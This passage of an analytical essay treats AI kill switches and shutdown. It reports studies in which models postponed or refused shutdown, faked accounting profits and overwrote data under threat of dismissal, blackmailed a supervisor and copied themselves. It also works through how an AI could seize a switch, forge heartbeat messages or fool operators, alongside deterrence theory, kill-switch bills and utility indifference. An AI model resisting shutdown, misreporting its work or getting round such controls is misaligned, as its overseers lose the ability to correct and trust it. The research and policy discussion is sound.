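One of the researchers replied that this reasoning has a narrow and a general version. In the narrow version, a model avoids a shutdown because the shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general version, training has made the model preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the narrow version explained everything they had seen, but did not rule out the general one.

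Armstrong's argument requires only the narrow version and a very large task. A model that resists so that it can finish ten maths problems has no reason to resist once it has finished them. But a model whose task is to make as many paper clips as possible never finishes, so resisting in order to finish is the same as resisting in order to survive. The maths experiments therefore support Omohundro's account of why an AI would resist. They also show that a clear instruction can outweigh that motive in these models when little is at stake, which is closer to what Thorstad would expect.

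### Shutdown requests that an AI can check

The maths experiments used essentially one task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns almost any recorded piece of work by an AI agent into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the recording at some point, insert a request to stop, and give the conversation so far to the model under test. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask to have the request's digital signature checked to see whether it comes from the operator. Carrying on with the work also counts as non-compliance.

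Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three datasets. They made six different requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems; 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands; and 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each dataset.

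Without the signature check, the seven models ignored many more requests, on average about 7% on SWE-bench Verified and 17% on Terminal-Bench 2. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the models had to read. The right response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped by a fake request (of 32) |
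|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored 23% of the real shutdown requests when it couldn't check them and none when it could. Only one fake request stopped it. This looks like caution about who was giving the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the real requests, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. If an AI shuts down whenever any text tells it to, anyone can stop it as easily as its operator can.

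A separate AI model sorted the reasons the models gave for not complying with the signed requests. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was that the request seemed suspicious (39%). Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first (26%). On SWE-bench Verified, more than half the responses gave no reason, and 14% claimed that the work was nearly finished. Survival is not among the main categories, although 8% to 17% of responses fell under "other", and models may also act for reasons they don't state.

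Doubts about the sender can't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. Kimi, for instance, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. In 19% of the non-compliant responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone by mistake. Even if every non-compliant response were real resistance, they would make up less than 1% of the SWE-chat tests.

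The models' responses to different requests also suggest that unfinished work is the motive. In all three datasets, the models complied most often when told that the team that requested the work had cancelled it. On SWE-chat, non-compliance was 0.3% for that message and 2.7% for a plain order to stop. A model trying to finish its task would have reason to accept a cancellation more readily than an order, while a model trying to survive would have no obvious reason to do so. The messages differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. A warning that the model had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text) could even backfire. Kimi responded to one such warning, which included an order to stop, by deciding to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

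Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score on their tests. Seizing the detonator is this kind of prevention. The researchers also tested only goals given to the models in their instructions, and an AI with a harmful goal of its own might resist more. Some models may also have recognised the tests. AI judges rated the conversations from the two benchmarks as almost certainly tests, but found those from SWE-chat much harder to tell from real use.

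In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether an AI would put pressure on its operator. According to Thorstad, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Lynch and colleagues wrote that models from every major provider they tested were at least sometimes willing to do harmful things of this kind, but that they knew of no such case in real use.

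### Does a worse threat cause more resistance?

If models resist in order to survive, they should resist more when they have more to lose. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this by telling the models that they would be deleted after the shutdown and replaced by a newer model. All three models still complied in every run. However, the researchers had kept the instruction that shutdown took priority, which had already reduced resistance to zero. The threat of deletion might have made a difference under the unclear instructions, when models had shown some resistance. Gemini also sometimes suspected that the shutdown message was a trick or part of the puzzle, so it may not have believed the threat.

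Other experiments suggest that threats can make models behave worse. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) studied when AI agents copy themselves without permission. In one variation, the agents had limited resources and were then told that they would be shut down if they failed at their task. Adding the threat made risky behaviour more common, although Claude models remained stable.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a simulated company's accounts. They told the models that they would be dismissed if the company made losses several years in a row, and that some of their actions might not be checked. The company made a profit for two years and then a loss for three. In five runs with each model, all the reports for the profitable years were accurate. The models reported false profits in 7 of 20 runs in the first year of losses, 10 of 20 in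 the second and 14 of 20 in the third. They often also overwrote the original data, and three of the four denied it even when shown the evidence.

The rise from 7 to 14 would be expected if the models feared dismissal, since each loss brought it closer. But the company was profitable in the first two years, so the models had no losses to hide, and their honest reports from those years don't show how they would have reported a loss without the threat. They might have faked some profits simply to please the board.

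Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 short scenarios that asked them to choose between accepting shutdown and doing harm to avoid it. Each model had to write one line of thought for users to see and another that would stay hidden and guide its actions. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its visible thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%, and it declined to choose in about a third of cases. Asking for a hidden thought invites the model to write something it wouldn't say openly, so GPT-5-Chat's 92.7% may partly reflect role-playing.

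Models can also act to survive when nobody tells them to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world needed energy and could gather it, share it, reproduce or attack one another. They shared energy when it was plentiful, but when it was extremely scarce, some of the larger models attacked in more than 80% of cases. Smaller models did not become aggressive. The models were trained on many human stories about scarcity, and may have behaved as characters in such a story would.

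The threats in the accounting and self-copying experiments differ from Armstrong's in what they punish. The accounting agent was more likely to be dismissed if it honestly reported a loss than if it faked a profit, so the threat rewarded dishonesty. In Armstrong's scenario, the operator with the detonator means to punish only defection, but an AI that can fake its reports well enough has much the same incentive as the accounting agent.

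## Can the threat be repaired by protecting the switch or rewarding cooperation?

The explosives deter an AI only if cooperation is worth more to it than trying to seize them (b > q1). People who want to repair the threat can therefore make the switch harder to seize, which lowers q1, or make cooperation more rewarding, which raises b. Nuclear strategists studied the problem of a vulnerable switch in the 1950s, when the United States relied on bombers that a Soviet attack might have destroyed on the ground.

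### A deterrent that invites a first strike

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American defence think tank RAND, disputed the belief that nuclear weapons deter automatically. He argued that an attacker fears only the weapons that would survive the attack. To retaliate, a force must clear six hurdles. It must work reliably in peacetime at a bearable cost and survive the first strike. People must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers must reach enemy territory, penetrate its air defences and destroy their targets despite civil defence. A force with a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle has only a 53% chance of clearing all six.

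Armstrong's AI can attack the detonator at the same points, by disarming the explosives (survival), fooling the operator (the decision) or blocking the signal (the order). Wohlstetter also pointed out that bases close to the Soviet Union were easier to attack with little warning. An operator has a similar problem, since someone close enough to judge the AI's behaviour is close enough for the AI to influence.

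Wohlstetter compared two powers with vulnerable forces to gunmen in a Western. Whoever shoots first survives, so waiting is extremely risky. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, examined this danger in "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. A temptation to attack that is too weak to act on by itself might grow as each side takes the other's fear into account.

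The same could happen between an operator and an AI. An operator who suspects that the AI will seize the switch will press it on weaker evidence. This raises the risk of a mistaken explosion and gives even a cooperative AI more reason to seize the switch, which gives the operator more reason to worry.

Protecting the switch makes both sides less likely to act too soon. In Armstrong's model, where q1 is 0.98, an AI whose b is 0.985 stops cooperating if it expects more than about a 0.5% chance of a mistaken explosion. If better protection brought q1 down to 0.3, even an AI whose b was 0.5 would keep cooperating at up to a 40% chance. The operator could also wait for better evidence before acting. Wohlstetter argued similarly that protected nuclear forces reduce the risk of accidental war because nobody has to fire them at the first alarm.

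In one way, the detonator is a better deterrent than a nuclear arsenal. Retaliation can't save the people a nuclear attack has already killed, so an attacker may doubt that it will happen. But blowing up a defecting AI stops the defection, so the operator has a good reason to carry out the threat.

But the AI may become able to defeat any fixed protection. Suppose it has a 70% chance of failing to capture a switch in a vault, and this chance halves every six months as the AI improves. If q0 is 0.99, q1 starts at about 0.30 and rises to 0.64 after six months and 0.95 after two years. An AI whose b is 0.5 would be willing to cooperate for about three months. The superpowers also improved their weapons, but each could see roughly what the other was building and respond. People could keep strengthening the vault, but they would have to stay ahead of abilities that the AI has reason to hide. The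 AI might even work on the software that protects the switch.

### Moving the switch out of reach

The simplest protection is physical distance. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told the journalist Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. An AI without a body can't plug it back in, so q1 may be low as long as the AI runs only on the unplugged servers and can't get anyone to help it. Vermeer thought a global cut-off would be almost impossible.

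Distance also makes the operator less informed. An operator in a remote bunker who sees only a summary of the AI's behaviour is hard for the AI to threaten, but may miss an open defection or mistake a fault for one. If the AI produces the summary, the bunker offers little protection.

### Several people with switches

If any one of several people can set off the explosives, the AI has to stop them all. Suppose it has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. It would then take 68 people to bring q1 below 0.5 in Armstrong's model. Adding people would help even less if they all shared a weakness. If a single forged message had a 95% chance of fooling everyone, q1 would be at least 0.94 however many people had switches.

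Adding people also adds false alarms. If each of the 68 has a 1% chance of pressing the button by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 50%. That roughly halves the value of both cooperation and seizure, so the threat deters no AI that would have defected without it. In this model, an extra person strengthens the threat only if they are more likely to withstand the AI than to press the button by mistake.

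Requiring several people to agree reduces false alarms, but then the AI doesn't have to stop everyone to avoid destruction. The table compares the possible rules for three people, each with a 1% chance of pressing by mistake. The strong AI has a 99% chance of stopping each person and the weak AI a 10% chance.

| Who must press | Strong AI disables the switch | Weak AI disables the switch | False alarm |
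|---|---|---|---|
| One person, acting alone | 99% | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 99.97% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 99.9999% | 27% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three operators to agree causes fewer false alarms than relying on a single operator. It also makes the switch harder for the weak AI to disable, but slightly easier for the strong AI, which has to stop only two of the three people and will probably succeed with both.

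### An automatic trigger

With an automatic trigger, an attack on the operator can cause the shutdown that the AI wants to avoid. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that each chip in a data centre could require a message from the authorities every minute, and stop if none arrived. The AI would then gain nothing by cutting the line or locking the operator out. It would have to forge the messages or make sure the authorities kept sending them. This lowers q1 much more for an AI that relies on force than for one that is good at deception.

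A trigger of this kind also doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to press a button. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, because a shutdown costs a company money and puts it behind its competitors. The Soviet Union had a related worry, that a first strike might kill the leaders who would order retaliation, so in the 1980s it built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to allow a nuclear launch even if they were dead.

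The drawback is again false alarms. A message every minute comes to 525,600 a year. If one in a million went missing at random, there would be about a 41% chance of at least one mistaken shutdown a year. The chips could wait for three missing messages in a row, but this would give the AI three minutes to act and wouldn't help in an hour-long network failure. Wohlstetter favoured the opposite rule for bombers that took off on an uncertain warning. They were to turn back unless they received an order to continue, so a broken radio could not start a war.

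An automatic system also can't decide that an alarm looks wrong. In 1983, Soviet satellite warnings showed five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A mistaken AI shutdown would be far less serious than a nuclear launch, but it could still do great harm. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that cutting off computing power would also stop the legitimate work of institutions that depend on AI (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026).

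### Explosives the AI doesn't know about

People could hide the explosives so that the AI never tries to disarm them, but explosives it doesn't know about can't deter it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't announced it yet.

Humans could announce that a switch exists and hide only its location, as navies do with missile submarines. Suppose the AI in Armstrong's model thinks there is an even chance of a second switch that it can't find. Seizing the first switch is then worth 0.49 to the AI instead of 0.98, and the threat deters any AI whose b is between 0.49 and 0.99. Searching for the second switch might also expose the AI.

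This works even if there is no second switch, as long as the AI thinks there might be. Bostrom describes an extreme version in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI might suspect that it lives in a simulation whose makers are watching it, and hold back for fear of them, although they don't exist. People would be relying on a belief they can't easily check and the AI might abandon as it learned more. A real hidden switch has to stay secret from an AI that may read its developer's documents, which gets harder as more people know how to use the switch.

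### Making cooperation worth more

The other way to repair the threat is to raise b. The AI in an earlier example expected 1,000 paper clips from cooperating and 4,000 from being in control, so its b was 0.25. If people gave it another 2,000 clips for cooperating, b would rise to 0.75. With q1 at 0.98, cooperating would have to earn it more than 3,920 clips in total, nearly everything it could gain from a takeover. If protecting the switch had lowered q1 to 0.3, a total of just over 1,200 would be enough. Protection and rewards therefore work better together than either does alone.

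Rewards give an AI with unlimited ambitions little reason to cooperate. If its b is one millionth, doubling its reward raises b only to two millionths. A much smaller reward could persuade an AI that would be satisfied with a modest amount.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "incentive methods", ways to control an AI by arranging its situation so that it has its own reasons to do what people want. Other agents of similar power might keep it in check, as the law and other people restrain a would-be thief. This fails if one AI becomes far more powerful than everyone else. People might instead reward cooperation by pressing a button, but as Yudkowsky warned, the AI could seize the button.

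Bostrom therefore considers an AI that wants cryptographic tokens, which are secret numbers its makers generate before they build it. The AI can recognise a genuine token but can't produce one. The makers store the tokens securely, hand them out steadily while the AI cooperates, and destroy the rest if it tries to take them. A takeover without the tokens would be worthless to the AI, so the scheme lowers the value of control as well as raising the value of cooperation.

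The token scheme works only if the makers can destroy the tokens before the AI reaches them. They would then be threatening the AI's rewards instead of the AI itself, and an AI that could seize Armstrong's explosives might well seize the tokens too. The makers would also have to give the AI exactly this goal, and if they could do that reliably, they might be able to give it a safer one.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a different kind of reward. They model humans and an AI with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. For example, each side might get 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking therefore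 gets a side 4 instead of 3 if the other stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. Humans and AIs could then make many small, mutually beneficial bargains, whose gains they would lose by going to war. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection many countries give to animals, would have little effect. If trade raises the value of peace in the example from 3 to 6, peace becomes possible because a side no longer does better by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0, so Schelling's problem of mutual fear remains.

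The gains from trade must also be large compared with what the AI could take by force. Economists point out that two parties can benefit from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does comparatively well. Trade is therefore better for the AI than having no dealings with people, but it may still be worse than taking their land, power stations and factories and using them more productively. The proposal looks strongest while AIs still depend on people for much of their work, and weakest against the very capable AI that Armstrong had in mind.

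### Promises from someone who holds a detonator

If a reward comes later, the AI has to judge whether people will keep their promise to give it. Once the AI has done its work, its operator may prefer to replace it with a newer model and avoid providing the reward. Bostrom notes that an AI might not trust people to keep such a promise, given their mixed record.

Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the right to be sued is useful to a company, because nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it if they had no remedy when it broke its word. An AI that can't sue its operator has no such remedy. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give it one, but the AI would then depend on courts that people run and laws that they can repeal.

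Protecting the switch makes this problem worse. An AI that can't interfere with the detonator also can't defend itself against an operator who breaks a promise. A lower q1 therefore strengthens the threat but may make the promise harder to believe.

The AI doesn't need complete trust, though. Suppose people promise it a reward that would make b 0.75, and it expects nothing if they break the promise. With q1 at 0.3, it will cooperate if it thinks they are more than 40% likely to keep their word. With q1 at 0.7, it needs to think they are more than about 93% likely to, and with q1 at 0.98, even complete trust isn't enough.

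Developers could build a reputation by keeping small promises to the models they have now. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so keeping them would let someone run an old model again, which makes retirement less final. But this costs little, so it is only weak evidence of whether a company would keep an expensive promise.

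### The AI Kill Switch Act

In 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, politicians in several places proposed kill switches for AI. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to write rules under which certain companies must keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

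The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

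The bill doesn't require the switch to work against an AI that tries to disable it. A regulator might argue that a company doesn't really have the ability to shut down an AI if the AI can prevent it, and the department could add such a requirement in its rules. The bill itself treats interference as an incident to report and respond to. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI hiding its abilities or intentions from a shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. If an AI sabotaged the switch, the department could order the company to shut the AI down, and the company would have to use a cruder method, such as cutting the power.

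Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to recent cases, including one in which an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others. An AI might have its best chance to seize a switch before release, when its developers are still finding out what it can do.

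The bill would penalize companies, not AIs. The department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either fine could exceed that income. For a company that earns a hundred times as much, the larger fine is about 15% of its income from the system. Such a company might also be tempted to hide an incident, since it could lose far more from a shutdown than the $2 million a day it risks by not reporting. An AI has a similar incentive to hide misbehaviour if its operator punishes only what they notice.

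Lieu and Moran say they want the switch so that people can slow down or shut down dangerous systems. They don't suggest that the prospect of shutdown will make an AI behave better. But an AI that minds being stopped has a reason to disable the switch, whatever the switch is meant for. One provision may weaken that reason by requiring a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights, which makes the shutdown reversible. An AI that expects to be restarted with its goals unchanged has less to lose than one that expects to be destroyed in an explosion, so it has less reason to resist. That also makes the switch less of a threat to it.

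The bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security at the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers then, but President Trump threatened before the elections to veto Democratic legislation (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

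### California, Britain and the ownership of the switch

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies should develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

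Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut those systems down. This requires more than having a switch, but a demonstration with a cooperative AI wouldn't show that the switch works against one that resists. These were still recommendations at the start of December, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

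The British government rejected a similar power that members of the House of Lords had called for (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) gives the government's reason: blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. Even if the AI could not reach a British switch, much of the AI would be outside the switch's control.

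Even within one country, a single switch may not be enough. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe possible interventions at several levels, from chips and data centres to software and networks. Each level has its own owners, who may have no connection to the company that developed the AI. At any level, an intervention can be narrow, such as disconnecting one chip, or broad, such as disconnecting a whole data centre, and broader ones do more collateral damage. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would have to find the source of the trouble, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention.

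When several owners each have a switch, any one of them can stop the AI only while it depends on all of them, as it would if it ran in a single data centre and needed that centre's power, chips and network. If it had copies in several data centres, each additional owner would make it harder to stop, because all of them would have to act and it would survive if just one was too slow, unwilling or deceived. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that responding to an AI agent that had escaped without its developer's knowledge might require a combination of broad interventions and more coordination.

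## How can an AI be made indifferent to the explosion?

Protecting the switch and rewarding cooperation both leave the AI with a reason to prevent an explosion. Armstrong would remove that reason by editing the AI's utility function. His method, utility indifference, makes an agent value both outcomes of a chosen event equally. Here the event determines whether the explosives go off, and the edit leaves the AI's other goals unchanged.

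### The toy version

In the toy model, the AI values control at 1 and an explosion at 0. Its makers can make it indifferent by raising the value of an explosion to 1. Open defection still has a 1% chance of failing for some other reason, but otherwise it ends in control or an explosion, which the AI now values equally, so open defection is worth 0.99 whatever p is. Seizing the kill switch first is worth 0.98. An AI that decides to defect will therefore leave the explosives alone, because dealing with them adds a risk and gains it nothing.

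A reader of Armstrong's online post asked why such an AI wouldn't just blow itself up, which is much easier than taking over. It might, if an explosion had a fixed score of 1. If the AI could reliably provoke the operator into pressing the button, and the explosives always worked, it would be certain to get 1, which is more than it could expect from defecting or cooperating. Armstrong answered that an explosion should be worth only what the AI could otherwise have expected, and his general version works that way.

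The general version also avoids having to find the right number. Nobody knows how much the AI values defection, so nobody can give the explosion the same value. Defection also has no single value, because control could mean owning one steelworks or every steelworks on Earth. The explosion's value varies too, because it could destroy every trace of the AI or leave a backup in another building, which the AI would probably prefer.

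### The random event and the new utility function

The general version relies on the random event X that the operator's button triggers in the toy model. With probability p, X = 1 and the explosives go off. Otherwise, X = 0 and they don't. The makers can set p very high, say at 999,999 in a million, but it must stay below 1 so that the AI can compare an explosion with the same situation without one.

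A possible world here is a complete course of events from beginning to end. The AI's original utility function, u, gives each world a number. The worlds in which X happens can be grouped by their exact history up to X. In every world in one such group, E, the AI has made the same moves and the operator has pressed the button at the same moment. The worlds differ only in the result of X and what follows. E1 contains the worlds in E where X = 1, and E0 contains those where X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the worlds in each, weighted by probability.

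Armstrong's new utility function, v, is then:

- u, in any world where X never happens
- u, in any world in E0
- u − U(E1) + U(E0), in any world in E1.

Suppose a paper-clip AI has taken over the steelworks and the operator presses the button. If the explosives fail, the AI expects 4,000 clips. If they go off, only clips in the warehouse survive, with an even chance of 50 or 150. U(E0) is 4,000 and U(E1) is 100, so the correction adds 3,900 to each exploded world. Those worlds now count as 3,950 and 4,050, which average 4,000.

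In a different history, the AI is filling orders when the operator presses the button by mistake. It expects 1,000 clips if the explosives fail and still 100 if they go off, so the correction adds only 900. An explosion is worth 4,000 to an AI that has taken over the steelworks and 1,000 to one that hasn't. Neither gains anything by blowing itself up.

### Why the AI ignores the explosives

The proof that v values E1 and E0 equally takes two lines. Every world in E1 receives the same correction, so the average of v over E1 is

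V(E1) = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0).

In E0, v is the same as u, so V(E0) is also U(E0).

Now consider an AI that is choosing a plan before X happens. If the plan leads to history E, the AI expects it to be worth

p × V(E1) + (1 − p) × V(E0) = U(E0).

The probability p drops out of every possible history a plan may lead to, so the AI makes the same choice whether the explosives work 1% of the time or 99.9999% of the time. In effect, it plans as if they will fail.

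New information doesn't change this. Anything the AI learns before X is a fact about the history so far. The worlds in E1 and E0 share that history, so the fact rules out either both sets or neither.

The AI also stops caring about anything that would happen only after an explosion. Suppose someone promises to make 500 clips on its behalf if it is blown up. This raises U(E1) from 100 to 600, but the correction falls from 3,900 to 3,400, so the explosion is still worth 4,000, the same as surviving. If someone promises the 500 clips if it survives instead, U(E0) rises to 4,500, but the explosion becomes worth 4,500 too, so the AI still doesn't prefer either result of X.

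The AI is indifferent only to the result of X, though, and may still care whether the operator presses the button. A press that fails to set off the explosives leaves an alarmed operator, who may try something else. If the AI expects 4,000 clips without a press but only 3,000 after a failed one, a press is worth 3,000 under v, and the AI still prefers to prevent the press.

### Why the histories have to match

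Adding the same correction to every exploded world doesn't work, although it would be simpler. An example with two equally likely histories shows why. The histories have the following utilities.

| | X = 0 | X = 1, original | X = 1, single correction | X = 1, matched by history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second history | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 1 when X = 0 and 0 when X = 1, so the single correction adds 1 to both exploded worlds. While the AI can't tell which history it is in, it expects 1 from either result and is indifferent. If it learns that it is in the first history, survival is worth 2 and an explosion only 1, so it has a reason to disarm the explosives. If it learns that it is in the second, it prefers to explode. Matching by history adds 2 to the exploded world in the first history and nothing in the second, so the AI stays indifferent even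 if it learns which history it is in.

Something as ordinary as a bet can break an AI's indifference. In *Utility vs Probability*, a later post in which Armstrong simplifies the idea, an AI may not care how a coin lands until someone it dislikes bets on heads. To be indifferent to X, an AI must therefore stay indifferent after anything that could happen before X.

A reader of Armstrong's first post suggested keeping the single correction but recalculating it whenever the AI learned something. Armstrong objected that an AI whose utility function changes with each new fact may seek out some facts and avoid others simply to change its goals. The reader replied that the function needn't change, because it could always contain the rule that stopping is worth as much as carrying on. Armstrong agreed, but said the rule had to compare worlds with the same history.

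A related result in his report makes v easier to apply. No one could list all the histories by hand, and even the AI will often be unable to tell two of them apart. For the two histories in the table, the AI can start by adding 1 to both exploded worlds. Once it can tell the histories apart, it can change these corrections to 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The average correction is still 1, so its earlier estimate was right for the two histories together. The AI has worked out v in more detail without changing it.

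This works only if p is the same in every history. The exploded worlds and the surviving worlds then contain the histories in the same proportions, so their averages under v match for any group of histories. If p were 0.9 in the first history and 0.5 in the second, the exploded worlds would average about 1.29 and the surviving ones about 0.33, even with the right correction for each history. Armstrong suggests that when p is constant, people can use a rough version of the AI's utility function that they understand to check whether the two averages agree.

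He is less confident about who should sort the histories. The AI would be much better at it than people, but giving it the job could be dangerous, especially if it is also improving itself and changing its view of the world.

The entry on Armstrong's proposal in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, concludes that his report posed the problem of utility indifference but didn't solve it. The entry considers a harder task, in which pressing the button makes the AI switch to a second goal, such as shutting itself down safely. A correction like Armstrong's compensates the AI for anything that goes wrong after a press, so the AI has no reason to keep its shutdown procedure working. Explosives work without the AI's help, but the objection matters if the AI can alter itself.

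### Why X should be a quantum measurement

In principle, X could be a coin toss or the future value of the stock market. Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement, such as whether a radioactive atom decays within a given second, because its probability stays fixed. An AI with good enough sensors might predict how a coin would land.

If it did, the formula could break down. To calculate U(E0), the AI adds up the utilities of the worlds in E0, each multiplied by its probability, and divides by the total probability of E0. If it has worked out that X is certain to be 1, the sum and the total probability are both zero, and zero divided by zero has no value. Depending on how the programmers wrote the code, the AI might crash or produce an arbitrary number. For the same reason, the makers can't use explosives that are certain to go off, since there would be no surviving worlds from which to copy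 a value. Armstrong's second choice is a coin toss in a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances make the result very hard to predict.

### Giving the AI a false belief instead

Since the AI plans as if the explosives will fail, its makers could try to make it believe this. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed doing so by giving every world with X = 1 a probability of zero and scaling up the probabilities of the other worlds so that they still add up to 1.

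Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect, but thought it unwise to make a developing superintelligence believe something impossible. The AI might discover that people had planted the belief and conclude that such beliefs made it less effective. And because it would still prefer survival to an explosion, it might try to correct the belief.

He also had other uses for indifference in mind, in which an AI given a false belief would survive to see it proved wrong. One is to stop an oracle AI from using its answers to manipulate people. Each answer would pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone read it, and the oracle would be indifferent to whether anyone read it. An oracle given a false belief instead would be certain that nobody would ever read an answer, and would then see people read one after another. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong describes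 indifference as often equivalent to an incorrect belief but "less fragile".

*Utility vs Probability* shows algebraically that changing how much an AI cares about an outcome can have the same effect on its choices as changing how likely it thinks that outcome is. Suppose an AI must choose between plans A and B before a coin toss that it can't influence. A produces three more clips than B if the coin lands heads, and four fewer if it lands tails. With even odds, A is worth half a clip less on average, so the AI chooses B. If its makers convince it that heads is twice as likely as tails, A is worth about 0.67 clips more, so it chooses A. If they leave its beliefs alone but make every clip count double when the coin lands heads, A is worth one clip more, so it also chooses A. Indifference is the extreme case of this reweighting, where the differences between plans in one set of worlds have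 no effect on the AI's choice.

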